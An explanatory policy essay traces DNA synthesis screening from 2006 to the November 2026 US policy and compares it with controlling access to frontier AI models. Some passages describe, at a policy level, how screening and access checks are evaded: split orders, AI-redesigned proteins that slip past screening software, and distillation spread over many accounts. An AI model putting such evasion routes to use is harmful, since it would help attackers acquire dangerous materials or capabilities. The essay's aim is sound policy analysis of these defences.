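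In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible. His article showed that many suppliers screened only some of their orders, or none. That summer seven companies formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

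The next attempt nearly produced a weaker standard. A group of German suppliers had drafted a code under which software compared each order with a public database and a human expert examined anything worrying. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to drop the expert and rely on an automated check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already screened better, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the human review.

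### How a supplier checks an order

Under the IGSC protocol, the customer gives a delivery address, institution, country, phone number and email address, and the supplier checks the customer's name against government lists of prohibited buyers. US guidance also lists warning signs, such as an unclear identity, a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job, or an unusual payment method.

Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with at least one general collection, such as GenBank, the US government's public archive of DNA sequences. Many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so the software also translates the order into proteins and compares those. Under the traditional US "best match" rule, the software flags a stretch of DNA if its closest known match comes from a regulated organism. Flagging every resemblance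 would give reviewers too many false alarms, because harmless species share many genes with dangerous ones.

A human expert examines each match and accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for more information about the customer. A laboratory studying a vaccine may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus, so the supplier independently verifies the customer and asks how they will use the DNA. If doubts remain, US guidance tells the supplier to contact a specialist coordinator at the nearest FBI office.

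Finally, the supplier keeps records of the order and the checks, which IGSC members retain for eight years. The 2010 US guidance recommended the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for illegal possession of a biological agent. The records let investigators trace a sequence that passed the original check.

The hardest part of screening is deciding which sequences to treat as dangerous. In 2010 a National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Suppliers therefore screened for organisms already on official lists. This rule is clear but misses dangerous genes from unlisted organisms. In 2023 US guidance extended the term "sequence of concern" to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, from any organism. The broader definition covers more dangerous sequences but requires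 judging what each gene does.

The White House, by contrast, narrowed its screening framework for regulated organisms in 2024. The draft covered every sequence found only in a regulated organism, while the final version covered only those known to contribute to harm. A regulated bacterium has thousands of genes for ordinary tasks such as digesting sugar, and investigating each one wastes experts' time. The narrower rule depends more on biologists having correctly identified the dangerous genes.

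Suppliers no longer have to write their own screening software. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a free system that compares orders with its database in encrypted form. The encryption keeps customers' designs confidential and prevents anyone from reading the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers a free, open-source alternative. These tools remove much of the expense for a small company, though it still needs people who can assess any matches.

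### Guidance that was meant to be easy to update

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first screening guidance in October 2010. Officials made it voluntary because they thought guidance would be easier to revise than a law as the science advanced, and that voluntary rules would require no new regulator. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcomed it as cheap, immediate and easy for other countries to adopt, and argued against anything stricter. Some people in the industry thought its standards were lower than the ones they already followed.

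In the guidance, HHS asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to detect regulated sequences as short as 200 base pairs, a limit it admitted was arbitrary. HHS left out oligos because it is harder to build a pathogen from them and because screening them would have been much more difficult.

Compliance seems to have been good. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found it widespread, although even federally funded researchers were not required to use a supplier that screened. The institute suggested adding that requirement, which a government advisory board had recommended in 2006.

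The guidance was much harder to update than its designers had hoped. HHS had promised regular reviews, but the government didn't start one until 2018, the year Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. That review lapsed. A new one began in August 2020, produced a draft in April 2022 and ended in October 2023, thirteen years after the original guidance. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, the revision cut the screening length to 50 nucleotides, extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA, and added advice for customers and for makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the user's own laboratory.

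In the same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that made screening a condition of federal research funding. The White House published the details in a 2024 framework, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes its two stages. From 26 April 2025, funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screened for sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, suppliers would have had to lower that threshold to 50 nucleotides and look for short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous.

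Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Under the order, NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security was to develop tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either had finished. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first deadline, he signed a new order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

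This left researchers unsure what applied to them. Some thought the 2023 guidance was back in force, and others thought the framework had abolished it. Epstein and colleagues describe the framework as rescinded, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, treats it as continuing until its replacement arrived. The replacement was due in August 2025 but came fifteen months late. During that time the existing rule was weaker because of an order that had called for stronger enforcement.

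### What tests of screening have found

In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people and is now tightly controlled under US law. Twelve of the suppliers belonged to the IGSC. The researchers had disguised the orders, so the result doesn't show that a supplier would fill a plain request for the virus.

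The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If so, the test is weak evidence of how suppliers would have treated an unknown buyer. It does suggest that suppliers may fill a suspicious order if the customer is connected with a respected institution, which is worrying if an attacker works at one or can pretend to.

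A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested only the software. Researchers from Microsoft, IDT, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience and several other organisations used AI to redesign proteins of concern, and some of the screening tools failed to recognise the results. The team then helped develop a patch, and the patched software flagged 97% of the malicious sequences. These figures don't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked. They are still the most encouraging evidence about screening, because the people who found the weakness included suppliers and toolmakers who could fix it. Any supplier that didn't install the patch presumably remained exposed.

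Neither test shows how well the industry performs as a whole. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies at about the time of the influenza exercise and found that practices differed widely, including how sensitive the software was and how carefully companies checked their own performance. They blamed the lack of standard oversight. An industry working group recommended a common set of test sequences in 2024, but its successor had not published one by June 2026. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) are more optimistic. Their Johns Hopkins University policy brief, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports that NIST has spent several years developing ways to measure what each tool can detect, with encouraging results.

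Even a high success rate may not stop somebody who can try several suppliers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, writing for the funder Sentinel Bio, set two targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen their orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order about 72% of the time. If results at different suppliers were independent, the chance that three in a row would all catch it is

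$$(0.8\times0.9)^3 \approx 37\%$$

This overstates an attacker's chances, because each attempt also risks a report to the FBI. It shows why reporting an order matters nearly as much as refusing it, since a customer who is refused but not reported is free to try another supplier.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the overdue replacement, NSTM-6. It again applies to recipients of federal life-sciences funding, who will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training company CITI Program, says the main change is from self-declaration to verification. NIST will set standards for screening services and test those services, and HHS will maintain a public list of approved suppliers.

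An approved supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screening service, check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the screening services will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A supplier therefore can't quietly drop a worrying case. NIST will decide which sequences are of concern and will run surprise test attacks on suppliers and screening services to see what gets through.

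Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties fall mainly on buyers, but a supplier that fails to qualify loses its federally funded customers, which would be a sufficient penalty for many American companies.

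*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. However, he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. NTI notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". A later president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as happened to the previous policy.

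The policy phases in over 340 days, so its last requirements take effect on about 11 October 2027. The framework it replaces would have shortened the screening length to 50 nucleotides in October 2026. Verification and penalties will therefore reach researchers about a year after the shorter screening length would have.

### Buyers and suppliers outside the rules

Roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, by the estimate that *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of worldwide purchases at 30% to 40%. If funded customers also account for three-quarters of the money, the policy directly covers

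$$0.75\times(30\%\text{ to }40\%)\approx 23\%\text{ to }30\%$$

of world purchases. Its indirect reach is greater, because a supplier that must screen for its funded customers may find it simpler to screen for everyone. Nothing requires this, however. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for checks, and those are the customers about whom the government knows least. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

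Foreign suppliers that want American business will also have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the IGSC and say they screen. Large exporters have the most to gain from joining and screening. A small company that sells only at home doesn't need the IGSC's approval or American customers.

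Buyers can also split up an order. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the researchers in the influenza exercise, told *Science* that an attacker might buy many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Each supplier sees only its own part, which may look ordinary. The 2024 framework would have made suppliers look for such patterns within one customer's orders, but no supplier can see what a competitor has sold. The clearing house that Church proposed in 2004 would have addressed this. Suppliers are reluctant to share orders because they reveal customers' research, so a modern version would probably need encryption like SecureDNA's.

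Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA without a supplier. A 2007 report on the governance of synthetic genomics had already named the owners of these machines as one of three groups that policy could address. The 2023 guidance recommended that manufacturers vet buyers, keep track of machines and build in screening, but people who commented on the draft asked how anyone would enforce this once a machine had left the factory. NSTM-6 addresses this more strongly by requiring new machines bought with federal funds to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that this doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

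Honest researchers need a public list of approved suppliers to know where they may order DNA, but the list also shows everyone else which companies have not qualified. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Requiring every supplier to screen is the surest way to have both a useful list and that uncertainty.

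How much these gaps matter depends on how dangerous one thinks synthetic DNA is. Epstein and colleagues describe sceptics who regard screening requirements as largely for show because laboratories already have safety oversight. Sceptics also argue that building a working pathogen takes practical skill that nobody can buy online, and that an attacker could obtain one in other ways. Gronvall still favours screening, but as one measure among many, alongside vaccines and hospitals prepared for an epidemic. The sceptics' opponents expect AI to supply more of the missing skill, which would leave DNA as one of the few things an attacker still has to get from someone else.

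### Bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers. The requirement would cover all companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop devices in the United States, whoever their customers are.

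PolicyRisk's bill-tracker entry, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists maximum civil penalties of $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. Suppliers would undergo audits and support a way of detecting split orders that protects customers' privacy. The campaign group ARI (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to update its rules at least every two years. That may be one of the bill's most useful provisions, since the guidance went thirteen years before its last revision.

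Several companies that the bill would regulate have endorsed it, including Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office. They already pay for screening and would like their competitors to do the same. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could protect them from new rivals. Free screening software and public standards from NIST would reduce that risk.

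On 3 June 2026, biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory that session. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it. In the letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats is "genuinely mixed", and they also base their case on older concerns. They want suppliers to record even harmless-looking orders so that investigators can later trace a threat assembled from several of them, and they expect this traceability to deter some buyers.

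Congress doesn't appear to have passed S. 3741 or a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, by early December. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then has to be reintroduced.

States have done little to fill the gap. A Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2021 after a local technology association objected to having rules that differ from state to state. California passed a narrower law in 2022 that requires its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards. Legislators in California and New York have since introduced bills to require screening more generally.

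### Europe, Britain and other countries

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would go further than NSTM-6. Every company that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU would have to screen orders and verify customers who buy sequences of concern, and sellers of benchtop machines would have to verify their buyers. National authorities would carry out audits, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. A supplier with annual revenue of $300 million (a hypothetical figure) could be fined up to $15 million, twenty times the maximum company penalty reported for S. 3741. The act was not yet binding in December 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

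In October 2024, Britain published guidance that resembles the American version of 2023. It asks suppliers to verify every customer, update customers' details every 18 months and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. Compliance is voluntary. New Zealand's government put a screening requirement into a gene technology bill, which has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

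The International Organization for Standardization's 2024 standard for synthetic genes includes screening. It covers sequences of 50 base pairs or more and requires suppliers to identify their customers. Compliance is voluntary unless a government or buyer insists on it, but the standard gives companies one set of requirements to meet instead of several.

### How long binding rules took

The table counts the years from the poliovirus experiment of 2002.

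| Step | Date | Years after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Church proposes screening every order | 2004 | 2 |
| Law against making smallpox virus | 2004 | 2 |
| Advisory board recommends a federal funding condition | 2006 | 4 |
| IGSC protocol | 2009 | 7 |
| Voluntary US guidance | 2010 | 8 |
| First federal funding condition due to start | April 2025 | 23 |
| NSTM-6 issued | November 2026 | 24 |
| NSTM-6 in full force | October 2027 | 25 |
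| US law covering every supplier | None by December 2026 | At least 24 |

One could instead measure the delay from 2009, since making a virus in 2002 was slow and costly. By 2009 a gene cost about a dollar per base pair, and low DNA prices were already leaving suppliers less money for screening. From 2009 to the full enforcement of NSTM-6 is 18 years. With either starting date, suppliers had a common protocol long before the government had a rule, and the government took about two decades to adopt the funding condition its own advisers had recommended.

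Technical difficulty explains some of the delay. In 2010 nobody could write a satisfactory list of dangerous sequences, and a strict law based on a poor list would have stopped much harmless research, as the 85% rule for smallpox threatened to do. But the funding condition required only a decision about which suppliers researchers could use, and most large suppliers were already screening. The government let one review lapse, spent three years on the next, and then discarded a framework nine days after it was due to start. Prices kept falling throughout, and by the time officials had agreed on how to supervise the suppliers, some customers had bought their own machines.

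## How far DNA screening is a model for AI access

DNA suppliers and AI providers both have many honest customers and a few who might do harm, and face similar practical problems in telling them apart. But bad requests are harder for an AI provider to recognise, and its mistakes spread further.

| | DNA suppliers | AI providers | How alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | About 200 for gene-length DNA | A handful for the strongest models | Similar |
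| Customer checks | Employer, address, publications, blacklists | Identity, ownership, location, payment | Similar for organisations |
| Splitting | Pieces bought from several suppliers | Requests spread over thousands of accounts | Similar |
| Careless competitors | Save the cost of checks | Gain the copiers' business | Similar |
| Do-it-yourself route | Benchtop synthesisers | Open-weight models | Further advanced in AI |
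| Sign of a bad request | A listed sequence | A pattern across many ordinary requests | Different |
| After one failure | The next buyer must order again | Anyone can copy the student for free | Different |
| Purpose of the check | Preventing harm | Preventing harm and protecting sales | Partly different |

### What the two businesses have in common

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China or the EU, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026), a guide by staff of the funder Sentinel Bio. Even fewer companies sell access to the strongest AI models, so governments should find them easier to supervise. But resellers also sell access, and someone trying to copy the best model can learn a good deal from the second-best.

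Customer checks are getting cheaper. The same guide cites a study in which an AI-assisted check of a DNA customer cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. The accounts that Anthropic reported in February for copying averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would cost roughly $54 at Claude Fable 5.2's price if each answer had 2,000 tokens. A human check would have added 26% to that cost, and an AI-assisted check would have added 2%. But DNA reviewers look at a scientist's employer and publications, and many honest AI customers have neither.

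The method should transfer best to AI tools for biologists, because most users of these tools have employers and publications. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of customer checks for such tools in *Know Your Scientist*, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules. They prefer this to filtering requests because nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do.

Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, recommends a shared, encrypted system to detect suspicious combinations of DNA orders split among providers. AI providers need a similar system to recognise someone who copies a model by splitting queries among them.

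Careless firms have an advantage over careful ones in both DNA synthesis and AI, but for slightly different reasons. DNA companies save money by skipping screening, and experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). An AI provider that ignores attempts to copy its model mainly gains sales. The leading providers have a reason to refuse those sales, because a good copy threatens their business, but a provider with a weaker model has less to protect.

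The comparison between DNA screening and AI access is weakest for people who make their own DNA on a benchtop synthesiser or run an open-weight model themselves. Few laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, and manufacturers can still build screening into new machines. Open-weight models, however, are already widespread, and their users can remove any safeguards. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks.

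### A supplier that detects half of all suspect requests

Suppose every DNA supplier detects half of the dangerous orders it receives, and each detection gives the police a chance $r$ of stopping the buyer for good. A buyer who otherwise keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1-\frac{1}{2}(1-r)}=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If nobody follows up on refusals, the buyer always succeeds eventually. If the police stop half of the buyers they hear about, the buyer's chance of success falls to 67%, and if they stop all of them, it falls to 50%.

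The Institute for Progress guide describes a fuller model, which also counts people who don't order because they fear an investigation. In it, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly above 50% to 60%. The guide compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The screening model depends on assumed chances of deterrence and arrest, so its general shape is more believable than its exact percentages.

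Suppose an AI provider blocks half of a copier's requests. The copier in the worked example wants 13 million answers, so it would send 26 million requests. Even if the provider charges full price for blocked requests, the bill rises only from about $1 million to $2 million. Fear of the police is also a weak deterrent for a company whose government defends distillation.

Providers usually can't recognise copying from a single request. If they could, they could close each account at the first request they detected, and blocking would be far more effective. Each account would then yield one answer on average, so at $100 per false identity, as in the earlier example, 13 million answers would cost $1.3 billion.

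A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of sequences, and an industry consortium has already categorised more than 1.1 million of them by risk. But when a copier asks an AI provider's model for help with a computer program, the request looks like anyone else's. If the two kinds of request are indistinguishable, a filter that blocks half of the copiers' requests will also block half of the honest ones. The provider has to wait for a pattern to appear across many requests, and it can't take back the answers it sends in the meantime. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to nearly double a student model's mathematics score, so a copier who wants one narrow skill might finish before a clear pattern appears.

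DNA suppliers may lose some of this advantage if people use AI to redesign known hazards so they no longer match the list, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns.

The cost of a missed request also differs. Suppose ten groups each make one attempt, and the check stops each of them with a probability of one half. If they are ordering DNA, about five will get it, and anyone who comes later must pass the same check. If they are copying a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is

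$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 99.9\%$$

If that group publishes its student's weights, the other nine can download them. Viruses also reproduce, so the contrast isn't perfect. The Institute for Progress guide says guarding live pathogens is about as important as guarding synthetic DNA, because someone who has a live pathogen doesn't need to build it. But passing on a virus requires handing over a physical sample, while a model's weights can spread around the world in a day.

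Finally, stopping half of the attempts to copy a model helps a business more than it helps a government trying to prevent a catastrophe. The provider may keep its lead, and the sales that result, for longer. The public gains very little if the copied skill is spreadsheet editing, and if the skill is breaking into computer networks, the public is safer only until one copier publishes a copy.

Mixed motives affect how far a government can trust companies to do the checks. A DNA supplier gains almost nothing by refusing an order, so it may screen only if the law requires it. An AI provider gains by refusing a competitor, so it will check more willingly but may also refuse rivals who pose no danger. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI had partly commercial reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an interface. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, which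 would at least separate decisions about danger from decisions about competition.

### The case for checking customers

Shevlane's argument for controlled access begins with the difficulty of withholding only the dangerous part of a technology. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, that often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use all of it, including its offensive output. If users instead reach a model through an interface, the provider can allow some uses, refuse others and change those decisions later.

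He also proposed limiting how many requests each customer can make, partly to prevent copying. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account made about 850 requests a day. With a daily limit of 100, the company would have needed eight or nine times as many accounts to make the same number of requests. But such limits suit today's agents less well than they suited the chatbots of 2022, because a programming agent that needs 50 exchanges for one task would reach the limit after two tasks.

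Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require companies that rent out chips to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks must. Above a compute threshold, the companies would have to identify a customer's owners, keep records and report anyone who fits a high-risk profile. They already track each customer's hours for billing, so they could measure compute without looking at the customer's data. They could also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export.

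Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by splitting large payments into sums below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try splitting computing jobs in a similar way, and they recommend that chip-rental companies share information to detect it. As with copying, antitrust law might hinder this.

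A copier wouldn't need to split anything. Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which one estimate puts at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The copy in the worked example takes about 14% of that, including its base run, and the imitation stage alone takes 0.02%. A chip-rental company that detected half of the customers above the threshold would still detect none of these copiers. Egan and Heim set the threshold high because watching every small job would burden honest customers and produce too much information to be useful. They say governments must manage the risks from smaller models in other ways. Their scheme is therefore a good way to find the developers of new frontier models, but not the people who copy them.

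### Access limits that buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner accepts that terrorists might one day use AI to build biological weapons or attack power grids. She doubts that governments can keep such abilities scarce, because any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. Governments would have to monitor a growing number of people, and the monitoring would become less effective over time.

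Toner calls the interval before an ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". If people can foresee a dangerous ability at time $t_1$ and almost anyone can get it at time $t_2$, the buffer is

$$t_2-t_1$$

Better testing and forecasting can make $t_1$ earlier, and someone who copies a model can't undo that. Access controls and safeguards against copying can delay $t_2$. Toner supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for months or years, provided governments use the time to build defences.

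*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes possible defences of this kind. It divides the path to harm into stages: an ability is developed, spreads, is used, causes a first harm, and then causes wider damage. Controls on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts later, by making harmful use more difficult, preventing an attempt from succeeding, or limiting the damage if one succeeds. DNA screening makes harmful use more difficult because it denies attackers a material they need. Heim co-wrote both this paper and the proposal for checking compute customers, so the two approaches are compatible. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, likewise says that preparation must not replace efforts to govern AI.

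The history of DNA screening suggests that a short buffer may not give governments enough time to act. Toner lists screening among the measures they could take during one. But the US government issued its first verified screening policy 24 years after scientists built a poliovirus, while followers have recently matched leading AI models within months. Bernardi and colleagues also note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. Her approach works best when work on defences begins long before the ability appears.

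### Guarding the DNA when the knowledge is free

Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that anybody can read the smallpox genome online, but the known samples of the virus are in two highly secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Someone who has the genome and a helpful AI model still has to get the DNA.

The main argument for guarding physical steps is that the checks there still work after a model has been copied. A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the customer used Claude, a copy of Claude or a textbook. Suppose an AI provider refuses half of all would-be attackers and DNA suppliers independently stop half of the rest, so a quarter get past both. If somebody then publishes a copy of the model without its refusals, half of the attackers get through, but DNA suppliers still stop the other half.

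The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and every landowner is a suspect. Training compute is like that imagined uranium, because reaching a given AI capability takes less of it over time. DNA is more like real uranium, because the smallpox genome stays the same length even as AI models improve.

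Sentinel Bio staff and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They judged DNA the most promising because almost every route to an engineered pandemic needs it and because a DNA order, unlike a pipette order, can reveal what the customer is making. Sentinel Bio funds work on DNA screening, so it isn't neutral, but the reasoning is sound.

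Laboratory skill is another barrier, though AI may lower it. In a trial partly funded by Sentinel Bio, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but the people who used them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Current models are much stronger, so the overall result is poor evidence about today's risk.

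DNA screening isn't enough on its own either. The materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and less than $1,000 today, so price is no longer a barrier. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls screening critical but wants it to be one of several safeguards, along with managed access to risky tools. By the same reasoning, checks on AI models would still be useful against people who can't find or run an unprotected copy.

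### Attacks that never leave the computer

A cyberattack needs no delivery from a supplier. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. No provider could have closed the attacker's account, and there was no later purchase to screen. Banks and the police can still watch for ransom payments, but not when the attacker wants to cause damage rather than collect money.

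Defenders therefore depend on repairing systems before attackers reach them. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to give them time. The company expected many others to develop similar models within six to 12 months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Zhipu apparently took about five months to reach a similar level in one skill, building complete exploits.

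Whether five months is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private window of $\tau$ years. Defenders finish their protection at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, and skilled adversaries find a substitute for the model, by distillation or another route, at a rate of $\lambda$. If both times are random with constant rates, the chance that defenders finish before the adversaries succeed and before the window closes is

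$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

In the paper's baseline, $\lambda$ is 0.95, so adversaries need just over a year on average. This value is assumed, not measured. The results below are for a five-month window.

| Average time defenders need | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 48% |
| 12 months | 29% |

Many defenders are slower than that. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that many systems remain unrepaired for months or years after a fix exists. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and similar models have greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. A longer head start and faster repairs would both help. In Commey's model, defenders who need 12 months on average have a 44% chance of finishing in time if the window lasts a year instead of five months. Halving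 the time they need would give them a 48% chance even with a five-month window.

Commey shows that restricting a model gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. A foreign intelligence service can distil a model or buy access through a reseller, while the volunteer who maintains a widely used program probably can't. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues similarly that attackers already avoid closed models, where the provider may be watching, and use open ones that are only months behind. Saxe would give defenders wide, monitored access to the best closed models and also release more open weights.

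This argument is stronger for closed models than for open ones, because the provider of a closed model can still cut off a customer. Publishing the weights also gives people with little skill or money an ability they couldn't have obtained by distillation. In Commey's model, which accounts for this, either restriction or release can be better, depending on how many such people there are and how much damage they do.

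So many serious software flaws came to light in October 2026 that some people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also thinks the strain on emergency response teams may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and defenders found many of these flaws first.

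Partial success helps more in fixing software flaws than in controlling access to models. If a provider blocks half of the people trying to copy its model, any one of the others can still publish a copy. But if half of the world's computers receive a fix in time, attackers can't use that flaw against them, however many copies of the model exist. For the other half, Bernardi and colleagues recommend measures that assume some attacks will succeed, including backup power for hospitals, spare capacity in essential services and regular practice in restarting a power grid.
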